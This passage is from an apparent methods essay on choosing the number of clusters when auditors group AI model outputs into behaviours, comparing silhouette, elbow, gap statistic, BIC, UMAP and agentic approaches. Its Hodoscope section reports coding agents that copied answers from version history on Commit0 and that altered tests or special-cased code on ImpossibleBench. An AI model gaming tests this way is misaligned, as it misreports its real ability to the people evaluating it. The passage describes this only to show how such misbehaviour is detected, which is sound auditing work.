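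The difficult step is building the null model, because the analyst has to decide what does not count as a group. In the survey, 7,434 people had no savings. Hennig and Lin included this spike in the null model, reasoning that many people would spend everything they earned even in a society without classes. An auditor with 90 identically worded refusals would face the same choice. The auditor's null model would also need to reproduce other sources of similarity, such as a shared topic or prompt, or similar length. Otherwise the test might detect these similarities and the auditor might mistake them for behaviours.

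### Exam questions without clear boundaries

Evidence suggests that some abilities of language models don't divide neatly. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) studied which questions 112 models answered correctly across ten tests. They trained a system to place each question and model in a shared space, using the wording of the questions and the record of right and wrong answers. A question's direction from the origin represents the abilities it requires, and its distance represents its difficulty.

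The researchers then used k-means to group the questions of MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects, by direction alone. Because these clusters contain questions rather than responses, they provide only indirect evidence about behavioural modes. With k = 57, the normalised mutual information between clusters and subjects was 0.38 or 0.41, depending on which language model first processed the text. This measure of agreement runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Questions in the same cluster often shared a subject, but most subjects were spread over several clusters.

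Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis with k from 37 to 87, using ten random seeds for each value. Agreement with the subjects was moderate at every k and barely varied between seeds. Silhouette scores were low throughout, so no number in that range produced sharply separated clusters. The researchers conclude that the models' abilities lie along overlapping directions. Clio's developers likewise observed that conversations form a continuum.

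If abilities are continuous, using k-means is like dividing a colour spectrum into bands, where any number of bands is possible and no number is correct. The consistent results across seeds don't rule this out, because k-means can cut a continuum in much the same way each time, and scores can stay the same while the clusters change.

The evidence for a continuum is incomplete. In the t-SNE example above, two perfectly distinct groups had a silhouette of only 0.04, and such low scores are common in spaces with many dimensions. The analysis also tried no value of k below 37, so it would not have revealed a few broad groups. Yao and colleagues found several peaks when they measured how closely questions from all ten tests matched the average direction, which suggests that some broad groups exist. Questions from one arithmetic test, ASDiv, also stood apart, but the models had answered only about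 4% of them correctly, so the system may simply have learned to predict failure on that test.

An auditor can describe a continuum without dividing it into clusters. Yao and colleagues drew an axis towards the average position of questions in three mathematics subjects from the average position of all other questions, then scored every question by how closely its direction matched that axis. One high-scoring question was from virology but required calculating how common a disease was. An auditor could similarly place responses on an axis from flat refusal to full compliance, and report how they are spread along it instead of how many kinds there are.

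### Comparing densities instead of counting clusters

An auditor who mainly wants to find bad behaviour may not need clusters. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares the actions of AI agents from different sources, such as two models taking the same test or one model under two conditions. The tool relies on the observation that misbehaviour is often more common in one source than in another.

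1. **Summarise.** A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out names of files and projects, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same description.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. **Project.** t-SNE places the summaries on a two-dimensional plot. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from the smaller sources so that the largest doesn't determine the layout.
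4. **Compare densities.** For every point on the plot, the software estimates how densely each source's actions are packed there, and subtracts the average density of the other sources. If the densities for three models are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the difference for the first model is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. The plot shows positive differences in red.
5. **Sample for review.** The software puts actions in an order for a person to read. It starts where the difference is greatest, then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on the difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. This favours suspicious areas without showing the reviewer the same behaviour repeatedly.

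The reviewer reads the original actions and decides whether any are misbehaviour. On Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code, this review revealed that some agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

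Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer must read before reaching the first confirmed case. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks can be passed only by cheating, and logs of iQuest, a coding model that could look up the answers in version histories. They averaged the figures over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
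|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| without comparing sources | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with random order, Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a reviewer reads to find one example of misbehaviour by a factor of about 6 to 23. The saving ranged from 5 actions on Commit0, where 17% of the target model's actions were misbehaviour, to 87 on ImpossibleBench, where about 1% were. These figures don't measure the effort to find every kind of misbehaviour. They also assume that the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight, which may be harder when nobody knows what to expect.

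Comparing sources clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench, and there the results without it varied widely between runs. On the other two tests, favouring crowded areas of the plot within a single source worked nearly as well. The HDBSCAN results bear on the choice of k because no single granularity suited all three tests. Zhong and colleagues gave that method an unfair advantage by choosing its minimum cluster size with knowledge of the answers, and the best sizes were 128, 256 and 2. An auditor without the answers would not have known which to use.

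Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs at least two sources and loses much of its advantage if they all misbehave equally often. They also acknowledge that a behaviour that occurs in very few logs may not form a visible concentration, and that some of the differences will be harmless, such as a preference for another way of finding bugs. Using t-SNE makes rare behaviours even harder to spot, because the plot may place a rare action among common ones. An exaggerated cluster is less serious here than in an ordinary audit, since the reviewer reads the actions themselves and wastes only a few minutes.

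Hodoscope searches without choosing k, but an auditor may still face that choice when writing up the results. On ImpossibleBench, the researchers read 12 actions and described several strategies, including changing the tests and adding code for special cases. This required deciding which actions belonged to the same strategy. Hodoscope also doesn't report how common each behaviour is, so an auditor who needs that figure must define the behaviour and count it separately.

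### Graded similarity in place of groups

Hard groups are also a problem when an auditor only wants to know how varied a model's answers are. Semantic entropy first sorts answers into clusters, so a tiny change in similarity can change the entropy a lot. If two answers share a cluster only when their similarity is above 0.5, a drop in similarity from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the entropy from 0 to 0.69.

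Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, works without sorting answers into clusters. As Hoche and colleagues describe it, the method treats the answers as a network and weights each link by the similarity between the two answers it joins. It then calculates the von Neumann entropy, which applies the semantic entropy formula to a set of numbers derived from the whole network (its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1) rather than to each cluster's share of the answers.

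A simplified version for two answers with similarity s calculates the entropy from (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers still give an entropy of 0 and completely different ones 0.69, as before. But the entropy is now 0.56 at a similarity of 0.51 and 0.57 at 0.49, so it no longer jumps suddenly.

The result still depends on the similarity scores, so inaccurate scores distort it whether or not the answers are clustered. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on how to combine similarities and too little on the similarities themselves. Kernel language entropy also measures the spread of the answers as a single number, which can show that a model's responses vary but doesn't identify the behaviours among them.

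## Choosing the number from the shape of the data

Kernel language entropy doesn't use clusters, but an auditor who has to list behaviours still needs to choose the number of clusters, k. Auditors usually calculate k from the distances between responses. They cluster the data once for each k in some range, score each clustering with a formula, and report the k with the best score. Many such formulas exist, and they don't need labels. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) compared 26 of them.

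The points 0, 1, 5, 6, 20 and 21 on a line are enough to show how the common methods work. They could be three pairs, or a group of four and a distant pair. The table gives the best k-means groupings and their scores. W(k) is the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres, which k-means minimises.

| k | Clusters | W(k) | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
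| 1 | 0–21 | 434.8 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 0–6; 20–21 | 26.5 | 0.838 | 61.6 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0–1; 5–6; 20–21 | 1.5 | 0.843 | 433.3 | 0.156 |
| 4 | three pairs, one of them split | 1.0 | 0.53–0.57 | 289.2 | 0.09–0.12 |

Higher scores are better for the silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz, and lower scores are better for Davies-Bouldin. At k = 4, splitting any of the pairs gives the same W(k), but two of the scores depend on which pair is split, so they are given as ranges.

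### The elbow

W(k) can always fall further as k rises, so analysts plot it against k and look for an "elbow", a bend after which extra clusters reduce it only slightly. They expect separating two real groups to remove much more squared distance than splitting one real group in half.

On the six points, W(k) drops by 408 from k = 1 to k = 2 but by only 25 from k = 2 to k = 3, so the plot bends at 2. Many plots start at k = 2, and then the values are 26.5, 1.5 and 1.0 and the bend is at 3. One published formula divides each drop by the next one, which gives 16 at k = 2 and 50 at k = 3. The formula therefore selects 3, even on the full plot, where most people would see the bend at 2.

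Schubert (2022) argues in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the two axes measure different things, so an angle between them has no meaning and stretching the plot can move the elbow. The curve also bends when the data has no groups. For points spread evenly along a line, k equal slices leave 1/k² of the original total, or 25%, 11% and 6% for two, three and four slices. Schubert traces the method to a 1953 article by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who already had doubts about it. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call it "statistical folklore".

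Embeddings tend to have the opposite problem, a curve with no visible bend. By a rule of thumb for evenly spread data in d dimensions, W(k) shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/d). In ten dimensions, ten clusters reduce W(k) by only about 37% from its one-cluster value, and the curve slopes gently all the way. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) plotted W(k) for the actors, actions and targets named in conspiracy posts, and none of the three curves had a clear elbow.

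### The silhouette by hand

If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the grouping is the average of s over all points. Take the point 6 when k = 2. Its distances to 0, 1 and 5 average 4, and its distances to 20 and 21 average 14.5, so s is 10.5/14.5, or 0.724.

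| Point | a, b (two groups) | s | a, b (three groups) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 20.5 | 0.805 | 1, 5.5 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 3.33, 19.5 | 0.829 | 1, 4.5 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 3.33, 15.5 | 0.785 | 1, 4.5 | 0.778 |
| 6 | 4, 14.5 | 0.724 | 1, 5.5 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 1, 17 | 0.941 | 1, 14.5 | 0.931 |
| 21 | 1, 18 | 0.944 | 1, 15.5 | 0.935 |
| Average | | 0.838 | | 0.843 |

The rule picks three groups by a margin of 0.005. If the distant pair moves one step further away, to 21 and 22, the averages become 0.847 for two groups and 0.844 for three, and the rule picks two. It now puts the four points on the left in one group instead of two, even though they haven't moved.

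Margins in real text can be nearly as thin. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) grouped 1,736 passages from articles about AI art, and the silhouette score peaked at 0.670 for k = 21, against 0.657 for k = 20. The researchers used 20 because 21 clusters included fewer usable topics. That seems reasonable, but it means they used the silhouette score only to narrow the choice.

A more serious failure for an auditor is that the rule can miss a small group that lies close to a large one. In the password audit, suppose that responses of the same kind lie at distance 1 from each other, poor programs at 1.5 from sound ones, and every program at 6 from every refusal. Two clusters, programs and refusals, have an average silhouette of 0.82. Splitting off the 30 poor programs as a third cluster is correct, but it cuts the average to 0.48 because the 180 sound programs now have a close neighbouring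 cluster, which sharply lowers their scores. The rule would choose three clusters only if the poor programs lay at least about 3.7 times as far from the sound ones as the sound ones lie from each other. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) warns more generally that unequal cluster sizes can distort the average.

Methods that discard points can also raise the silhouette score by discarding the difficult ones. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) defines the silhouette over only the points that HDBSCAN has not labelled as noise, as is common. *BioArtlas* (2025), which grouped works of art made with biological material, reached 0.887 with DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN that uses one fixed distance cut-off. DBSCAN had discarded 71.6% of the works and put the rest in two clusters. A hierarchical method that kept every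 work scored 0.664 with 15 clusters. A silhouette score from a density-based method such as DBSCAN or HDBSCAN means little unless the auditor also reports the share of points discarded as noise.

### Calinski-Harabasz and Davies-Bouldin

The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the squared distance that the clusters explain with the squared distance left inside them, and divides each by a count that offsets the advantage of having more clusters. For n points it is

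CH = [(W(1) − W(k)) / (k − 1)] / [W(k) / (n − k)]

For three pairs, this is (433.3/2) / (1.5/3), or 433.3. The index favours three groups by a wide margin, whereas the silhouette scores were close. The index has the same form as the F statistic, which tests whether groups have different averages. Schubert points out that it cannot serve as a significance test here, because k-means has already arranged the groups to make the ratio large.

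The Calinski-Harabasz index uses squared distances to cluster centres, so it works best for round clusters of similar width. On other data it may keep rising with k and never reach a maximum. *Unveiling 3D Ocean Biogeochemical Provinces in the North Atlantic* (2025) applied three rules to one UMAP projection of ocean measurements. The silhouette selected eight clusters and Davies-Bouldin selected ten, while Calinski-Harabasz had a small local peak at 13 but was rising again at the largest k tested.

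The Davies-Bouldin index looks for each cluster's worst neighbour. If S is the average distance from a cluster's members to its centre, and M the distance between two centres, the index is

DB = average over clusters i of the largest (S_i + S_j) / M_ij

A low value means clusters are narrow compared with the distance between them. Three pairs have S = 0.5 each and centres at 0.5, 5.5 and 20.5. Their worst ratios are 1/5, 1/5 and 1/15, which average 0.156.

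The table's last row shows the weakness of the Davies-Bouldin index. A cluster with one member has no width, so creating such clusters can lower the index. On the six points, the index improves from k = 3 to k = 4 and again at k = 5, and it reaches a perfect 0 when every point is its own cluster. The silhouette avoids this because, by convention, it scores the only member of a cluster as 0.

Like the silhouette, neither index can return k = 1. This affects *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, which measures a model's uncertainty by grouping ten sampled answers to a question. The method rejects groupings that contain a loose cluster, then looks for an elbow in the Davies-Bouldin scores, or takes the lowest score if there is no elbow. It allows a single cluster only if all ten embeddings are practically identical, so ten differently worded versions of one answer would normally count as at least two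 meanings. The researchers set the two thresholds that control the result by testing how well the final entropy predicted wrong answers. An auditor looking for unlisted behaviours can't set them this way because there is no answer key to test against.

### The gap statistic and its one-standard-error rule

*Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) replaced the visual search for an elbow with a comparison against data that have no groups.

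1. Cluster the real data for each k, starting at 1, and record ln W(k).
2. Generate B artificial datasets of the same size, with points scattered evenly through a box that covers the real data. Cluster each one for every k and record ln W*(k).
3. Calculate Gap(k), the average of ln W*(k) minus ln W(k). A large gap means that the real clusters are much tighter than clusters in shapeless data.
4. Calculate the standard error s(k), which is the standard deviation of the artificial values multiplied by √(1 + 1/B).
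5. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s(k + 1).

The last step is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the first k where adding another cluster would not increase the gap by more than the simulation noise. The comparison starts at k = 1, so one possible result is that the data has no separate groups.

R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, includes an artificial example with gaps of 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8, 5 and 4 for 1 to 8 clusters. With the example's standard errors, Tibshirani and colleagues' original rule selects 3 clusters, but doubling those errors would change its choice to 1. The highest gap is at 6, and a variant that takes the smallest number of clusters whose gap is within one standard error of the highest selects 5. By default, the software uses another variant and sums plain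 distances, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues used squared ones. Two auditors who both report "the gap statistic" may therefore have calculated different things.

Stopping at the first plateau favours broad groups. If responses divide into programs and refusals, and the programs divide again, the gap may level off at two clusters and rise again at a higher number, but the rule will already have chosen two. The box is also a crude null model for text, because it lacks the harmless similarities, such as a shared topic, that ordinary responses have.

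### BIC for Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture treats the responses as random draws from k bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, width and direction. Software looks for the clouds that make the observed data most probable, and that probability is the likelihood L. Extra clouds can always raise L, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

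Here p is the number of quantities the software estimated, and n is the number of responses. The auditor selects the k with the lowest BIC. Unlike the silhouette, BIC can compare k = 1 with larger values of k.

The penalty depends heavily on which shapes the analyst allows. In 50 dimensions, a cloud of any width and direction takes 1,326 numbers to describe: 50 for its centre, 1,275 for its shape and one for its share of the data. With 1,000 responses, each additional cloud adds 1,326 × ln 1,000, or about 9,160 points, to the penalty. A perfectly round cloud takes 52 numbers and adds about 359 points. An analyst who allows any shape will therefore tend to find fewer clusters in the same data than one who allows only round clouds.

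BIC also counts bell-shaped clouds rather than groups, and a curved or lopsided group may need several clouds to cover it. Identical responses cause a different problem. If a model gives the same refusal 90 times, a cloud can shrink onto that single point, making L grow without limit. Software prevents this by setting a minimum width for each cloud, but the result can depend on that minimum.

*X-means* keeps adding k-means clusters while BIC improves, but Schubert reports that the BIC formula in the original version appears to contain an error. On data with 25 groups, the original returned 100 clusters when the limit was 100, and a corrected version returned 25. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* used X-means after its elbow plots were unclear, and obtained 73 clusters of actors, 159 of actions and 82 of targets.

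### Tests on data with known groups

Schubert compared the rules on artificial data. Every rule in the table below found three groups when the data had three well-separated groups. The harder tests used 25 groups, some touching, and evenly spread points with no groups. The results are for the wider of two ranges of k.

| Rule | 25 groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| Eight formulas for finding the elbow | 3 to 38 | 4 to 6 |
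| Silhouette | 21 | 4 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 21 | 4 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 25 | 20 |
| BIC (corrected) | 25 | 1 |

The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin give 21 clusters because they leave touching groups joined. The gap statistic gave unstable results on the harder data and, although it is designed to detect when data has no groups, it didn't do so for the evenly spread points. Schubert recommends Calinski-Harabasz, BIC or the gap statistic over the elbow, but adds that no value of k is optimal and that preparing the data properly matters more. *Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation* (2026) cites Schubert when it describes the silhouette as highly effective and reliable for choosing k. Schubert's results don't support that much confidence, although the silhouette did better than most elbow formulas.

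The right k does not guarantee the right groups, as the handwritten digits showed, and a wrong k can do better. Simpson and colleagues show a dataset with four known groups that k-means groups visibly better with k = 3 than with k = 4. They therefore test whether an index ranks all the candidate groupings sensibly, as well as whether its top choice is right. In one of their examples, the silhouette and another index both ranked the true grouping first. Across all the candidates, however, the correlation between score and true quality was 0.77 for the silhouette and 0.04 for the other index. In that case, an auditor whose software never produces the ideal grouping would be much better off using the silhouette.

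Different rules can select different numbers of clusters, so choosing a rule is also a way of choosing the granularity. *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies* (2026), which groups pieces of scientific software by how they use a processor, evaluated six rules. It dropped Davies-Bouldin and BIC because neither ever selected two clusters, and settled on two as the easiest to interpret. Removing the rules that gave other answers makes the remaining ones agree more than the full set did, though two clusters may well be the most useful description.

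### Why embeddings have low silhouettes

Analysts often treat an average silhouette score above 0.7 as a sign of strong clustering, above 0.5 as reasonable and above 0.25 as weak. Text embeddings rarely score near the higher thresholds, because distances between points become more similar as the number of dimensions grows.

Suppose two groups differ by ten standard deviations along one dimension, and responses also vary randomly in all d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance is about 2d within a group and 2d + 100 between groups. The silhouette is then roughly 1 − √(2d / (2d + 100)), which is 0.59 with ten dimensions, 0.18 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. It falls because random variation in the other dimensions adds equally to both squared distances, even though the groups remain just as distinct and hardly overlap along the dimension that separates them.

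*Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) shows that when the largest and smallest distances converge in this way, many of these indices converge to a constant, and concludes that they become unreliable. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, reaches a different conclusion about choosing k. An auditor needs the score to be higher at the right k than at neighbouring values, and a score that is low everywhere can still have a clear peak. Powell simulated five round groups in 5 to 350 dimensions and measured how sharply 24 indices peaked at five. As dimensions were added, the peak stayed as sharp or became sharper for all but one index. Accuracy improved with more dimensions even when half of them were irrelevant.

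Powell's tests were favourable, though, because the groups differed in either all or half of the dimensions, so adding dimensions also added information about the groups. A subtly sabotaged program may differ from a sound one in very few directions of an embedding, whereas a refusal may differ from an agreement in many. Stray points caused more errors than extra dimensions did. When Powell added random points equal to 1% of the total, several indices already failed often, and at 10% every index found the right number less than about a fifth of the time.

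A low silhouette on embeddings is therefore hard to interpret. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) found low scores at every k on embeddings from a Llama model, attributed them to distances between points becoming similar, and kept the clusters. That may be correct, but data with no groups would also score low. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026), a study of students' activity records, the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin together selected five clusters, with a silhouette of 0.333, but HDBSCAN labelled every student as noise. The researchers kept the five clusters and left HDBSCAN out, although HDBSCAN's result could also mean that the students form a continuum.

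### Four rules, four answers

Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, applied several rules for choosing the number of clusters to records of how students used an AI tutor in a university course. Each of the 203 records covers one student in one semester and gives the percentage of that student's messages in each of eight categories, such as requests for writing. The records describe user behaviour, not model outputs, but an auditor's described features might take the same form. The researchers grouped the records with k-means.

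| Rule | Selected k |
|---|---|
| Silhouette, k from 2 to 6 | 6 |
| Silhouette, k from 2 to 12 | 8 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 10 |
| Gap statistic, one-standard-error rule | 2 |

The silhouette score was first highest at the largest k tested, which usually means that the range is too short. When the researchers extended the range, the peak moved to eight. Every grouping with more than six clusters left at least one student alone in a cluster, and the Davies-Bouldin index tolerates single-member clusters, which may partly explain its result. The gap statistic's result is also doubtful, because its evenly scattered comparison data did not limit the percentages of a student's messages to a total of 100. The data could therefore include impossible students, with 80% of their messages in one category and 70% in another.

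Dong and colleagues also checked which groupings reappeared when the sample changed. They drew 203 records at random with replacement, removed the repeats, and clustered the roughly 128 different records that this leaves. They then assigned all 203 students to the nearest of the new centres and compared the result with the original grouping. They did this 200 times for each k. Only k = 2, 9 and 10 reached the pass mark, a median adjusted Rand index of at least 0.60, so both of the silhouette's choices failed. The groupings for k = 9 and 10 contained single-student clusters. For k = 2, the middle 90% of the index values ran from 0.235 to 1.000, so some samples produced a very different division.

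The original six groups did not differ clearly in average assignment scores either. Dong and colleagues decline to call any of the groups learning styles, which seems right. If they had run only the silhouette, and only over the first range, they could have reported six types of student and justified the number with a standard method.

### One answer from four methods

Agreement between rules can also mislead. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, looked for "attractor states", stable patterns that a model's responses tend to settle into. The author gave DeepSeek V3 each of the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection, followed by the same question, which asked the model to "deeply feel into" whichever part of it was "most alive right now". The author embedded the 1,000 replies, reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP, and looked for clusters.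 DBSCAN, the silhouette, Davies-Bouldin and BIC for Gaussian mixtures all gave five. The author took this as a good consensus and a tentative sign that the clusters were real.

All four methods used the same UMAP coordinates, so their results were not independent. UMAP distorts density and can produce clear gaps where the original embeddings have faint ones or none. Once a projection contains five tight, well-separated islands, any sensible method will count five, whether the islands come from the model's behaviour or from UMAP. The agreement does show that the five islands in this projection were distinct, which was not guaranteed, since three rules gave three different results on the ocean projection. It does not show that the replies formed five groups in the original embeddings.

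Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, measured how large this effect can be. The study covers 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka Empire kept records, each described by 27 measurements. After UMAP reduced these to two dimensions, HDBSCAN found three clusters with a silhouette of 0.817 on the projection but 0.062 on the original measurements. Contreras then shuffled each measurement among the khipus, which destroys any relation between measurements, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. In about 158 of those runs, the silhouette on the projection was at least 0.817. The three clusters corresponded to how completely cataloguers had recorded the twist of the cords.

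The choice of projection can change the number of clusters as well as their score. *Comparing dimensionality reduction methods for local structural identification in colloidal systems* (2025) grouped the particles of one material by their surroundings, using Gaussian mixtures, BIC and a step that merges overlapping clusters. It found 8, 11 or 16 clusters depending on which of three dimensionality reduction methods was applied first, with UMAP giving 16. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) clustered 100 cities on various UMAP projections, and the results only partly matched the clusters from the full data, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.342 to 0.612. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) explains that a silhouette calculated on a projection can show that one projection looks cleaner than another, but not whether the separation exists in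 the original data.

More independent evidence for the five attractor states would come from clustering the original embeddings, repeating UMAP with other seeds and settings, or running shuffled data through the whole procedure, as Contreras did. None of these would address a commenter's objection that the clusters may depend on the prompt, since every reply answers the same unusual request for feelings. The commenter suggested asking something very different, such as "Describe your current processing state", and checking whether the same clusters returned. If they did not, the author would have mapped only how conversations interact with one way of asking for a self-report. The author welcomed the suggestion.

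*Mapping LLM attractor states* contains some evidence that its clusters partly reflect what the conversations were about. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the five clusters was "sensual / embodied". A simple classifier given only the embedding of the conversation predicted the cluster of the reply with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The author presents this as a possible way to screen prompts for dangerous states, but the classifier would also succeed if the clusters mostly reflected the subject of the conversation. Another cluster was "non-english", which probably reflects the language of the replies rather than a state of the model. When a reader asked why those replies had not been translated, the author agreed that it would have been a good idea.

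## Choosing the number by what readers can understand and use

Even if the five clusters in *Mapping LLM attractor states* were perfectly separated, readers would learn little about how the model behaves from a cluster called "non-english". In a competing approach to choosing k, the auditor picks the level of detail at which people can name the clusters, tell them apart and act on them. This approach doesn't require assuming that the model has a true number of behavioural modes.

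The grouping that is easiest to understand can differ from the most useful one. In the password audit, anyone can sort the responses into "refuses" and "supplies a program". A third cluster for the 30 poor programs is just as easy to name, but someone who sees only the text may not be able to tell a poor program from a sound one. That distinction still matters most in practice, because a company could use the sound programs but would have to discard the poor ones. Readers would easily see the difference between curt and apologetic refusals, but they would not act on it.

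### Informative names or simple ones

The more colour words a language has, the more precisely it can describe colours, but the harder it is to learn. Linguists have found that real languages balance precision and ease of learning well. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, treat cluster names as words and look for a number of clusters, k, that strikes a similar balance.

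Readers can learn more from a larger number of clusters even if they confuse them more often. If a reader sorts responses into two equal clusters and is right 90% of the time, each choice gives about 0.53 bits of information about the true cluster. With 16 equal clusters and 60% accuracy, the reader makes four times as many mistakes, but each choice gives about 1.47 bits if the errors are spread evenly.

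Miller and Alexander tested the idea on Twitter users' bios rather than on model outputs. They used seven sets of about 22,000 to 42,000 bios each, from people who mentioned American political figures and events between 2018 and 2021.

1. They embedded the bios and grouped each set with Gaussian mixtures, once for every k from 2 to 50.
2. Google's Gemini Pro model named every cluster.
3. For each grouping, they gave Gemini Pro 1,000 of the bios one at a time, with the list of names, and asked which cluster each bio belonged to.
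4. For comparison, they also put bios into clusters at random and ran the same test.

Accuracy, the share of bios that Gemini Pro placed correctly, fell steadily as the number of clusters rose. Adjusted mutual information measures how much Gemini Pro's choices reveal about the real clusters, corrected for chance. It rose to a peak at about 20 clusters and then slowly declined.

To combine the scores, Miller and Alexander calculated how many standard deviations the real clusters scored above the random ones at each k, and ranked the 49 values of k on each score. Small values of k tended to rank best on information and large ones on accuracy. The two rankings crossed several times between 16 and 22 clusters, which they propose as the best range.

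The crossing point depends partly on which values of k they tried. If one ranking fell steadily from best at k = 2 to worst at k = 50 and the other did the opposite, the lines would cross at 26, or at 51 if the values went up to k = 100. The peak at about 20 doesn't depend on the ranks, so it gives the range some independent support.

The random clusters also scored higher than they should have. A bio's random cluster has nothing to do with its text, so adjusted mutual information should stay near 0 at every k, but it rose as k increased until it matched or passed the score of the real clusters. Miller and Alexander suspect that a few extreme values raised the average, but the baseline is an important part of their argument for 16 to 22 clusters.

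An auditor would do better to reuse the test than to copy the number, because political Twitter bios give no reason to think that a model's responses to requests for code would also need about 20 names. The colour analogy doesn't determine the number either, because it describes a frontier of groupings that can't be made simpler without becoming less informative, and a frontier usually contains many values of k.

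### Readable names for arbitrary groups

A plausible name is almost no evidence that a cluster is real, because a language model will name any cluster it is given. Gemini Pro named even the random clusters, whose members were no more alike than bios picked at random from the whole set. A full table of plausible names is not much better evidence.

The sorting test partly meets this objection because it checks whether a name can be used to pick out the right items. Miller and Alexander found that Gemini Pro was right more than half the time once a bio's embedding was closer to the correct name than to any other by at least 0.1 in cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two embeddings point the same way. At a margin of 0.2, it was right about 75% of the time. They estimate that going from 10 clusters to 40 cuts the odds of a correct answer by more than half, even when these similarities stay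 the same. If an auditor splits one kind of refusal into two clusters whose names sound different but fit the same responses, the test should expose the split.

Groups can pass the test without being separate modes. Suppose flattery varies smoothly and an auditor divides it into "mild", "moderate" and "strong". Readers could sort most responses correctly, and would do far better than with random groups, even though the boundaries are arbitrary. A cluster can also be easy to recognise but useless. In Miller and Alexander's example of weather tweets, a bot's repeated advice to check an app forms its own cluster. In an audit, a stock disclaimer could similarly group responses that differ in every way that matters.

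The objection therefore holds against anyone who offers good names as proof that the behaviours exist. It is weaker against an auditor who has what Hennig calls a constructive aim and says they want a useful division. That auditor should still run the sorting test, preferably on responses not used to form or name the clusters.

### Agents that merge and split categories

In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) have language models judge how detailed the categories should be while building them. They argue that clustering has no single right answer, so a fixed procedure will suit some collections of text and fail on others. The user can supply a range for the number of clusters, k, and a sentence on what the clusters are for, such as "cluster by issue type". An "orchestrator" model then chooses which of several specialised agents to run next.

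1. Six or seven proposers each read a random sample of texts and draft a list of named clusters. The orchestrator tells some to split finely and others to merge when in doubt.
2. A synthesizer combines the drafts into one list, merging more or less readily to land inside the user's range.
3. An auditor takes texts that no agent has read and assigns each to a cluster or to "none", with a confidence score from 1 to 5.
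4. A critic looks for overlapping clusters, gaps, clusters much broader than others, unclear boundaries, descriptions that fit only the examples, and a total outside the range.
5. An investigator searches the texts to settle particular doubts, such as whether two clusters should merge, and recommends a change or none.
6. The orchestrator accepts or rejects the recommendation and repeats the checks. It can stop when the critic has no serious complaint, the auditor can place more than 85% of texts, and average confidence in every cluster is at least 4, or when recent changes have stopped helping.
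7. A cheaper model assigns every text to a cluster, using only the names and descriptions.

The investigator can improve the categories in ways that a distance formula could not. In one collection of bank customers' questions, the first list had clusters for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and new PINs, but none for people who wanted to change a working PIN. The auditor kept placing such questions in the nearest cluster with low confidence. The investigator found 40 of them and recommended a new cluster, which ended up with 34 questions, all correctly placed.

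Löwe and Silcock tested the system on seven labelled collections, none of them model outputs. When every method that needed the number of clusters (k) received the number in the labels, the system's average adjusted Rand index was 0.56. The next best method, k-means on embeddings from a language model, averaged 0.38. They also ran the system with a range of 20% either side of the labelled number, and with no range.

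| Texts | Labelled categories | Clusters with range (ARI) | Clusters without range (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions | 77 | 83 (0.65) | 72 (0.66) |
| Assistant queries | 150 | 151 (0.81) | 177 (0.33) |
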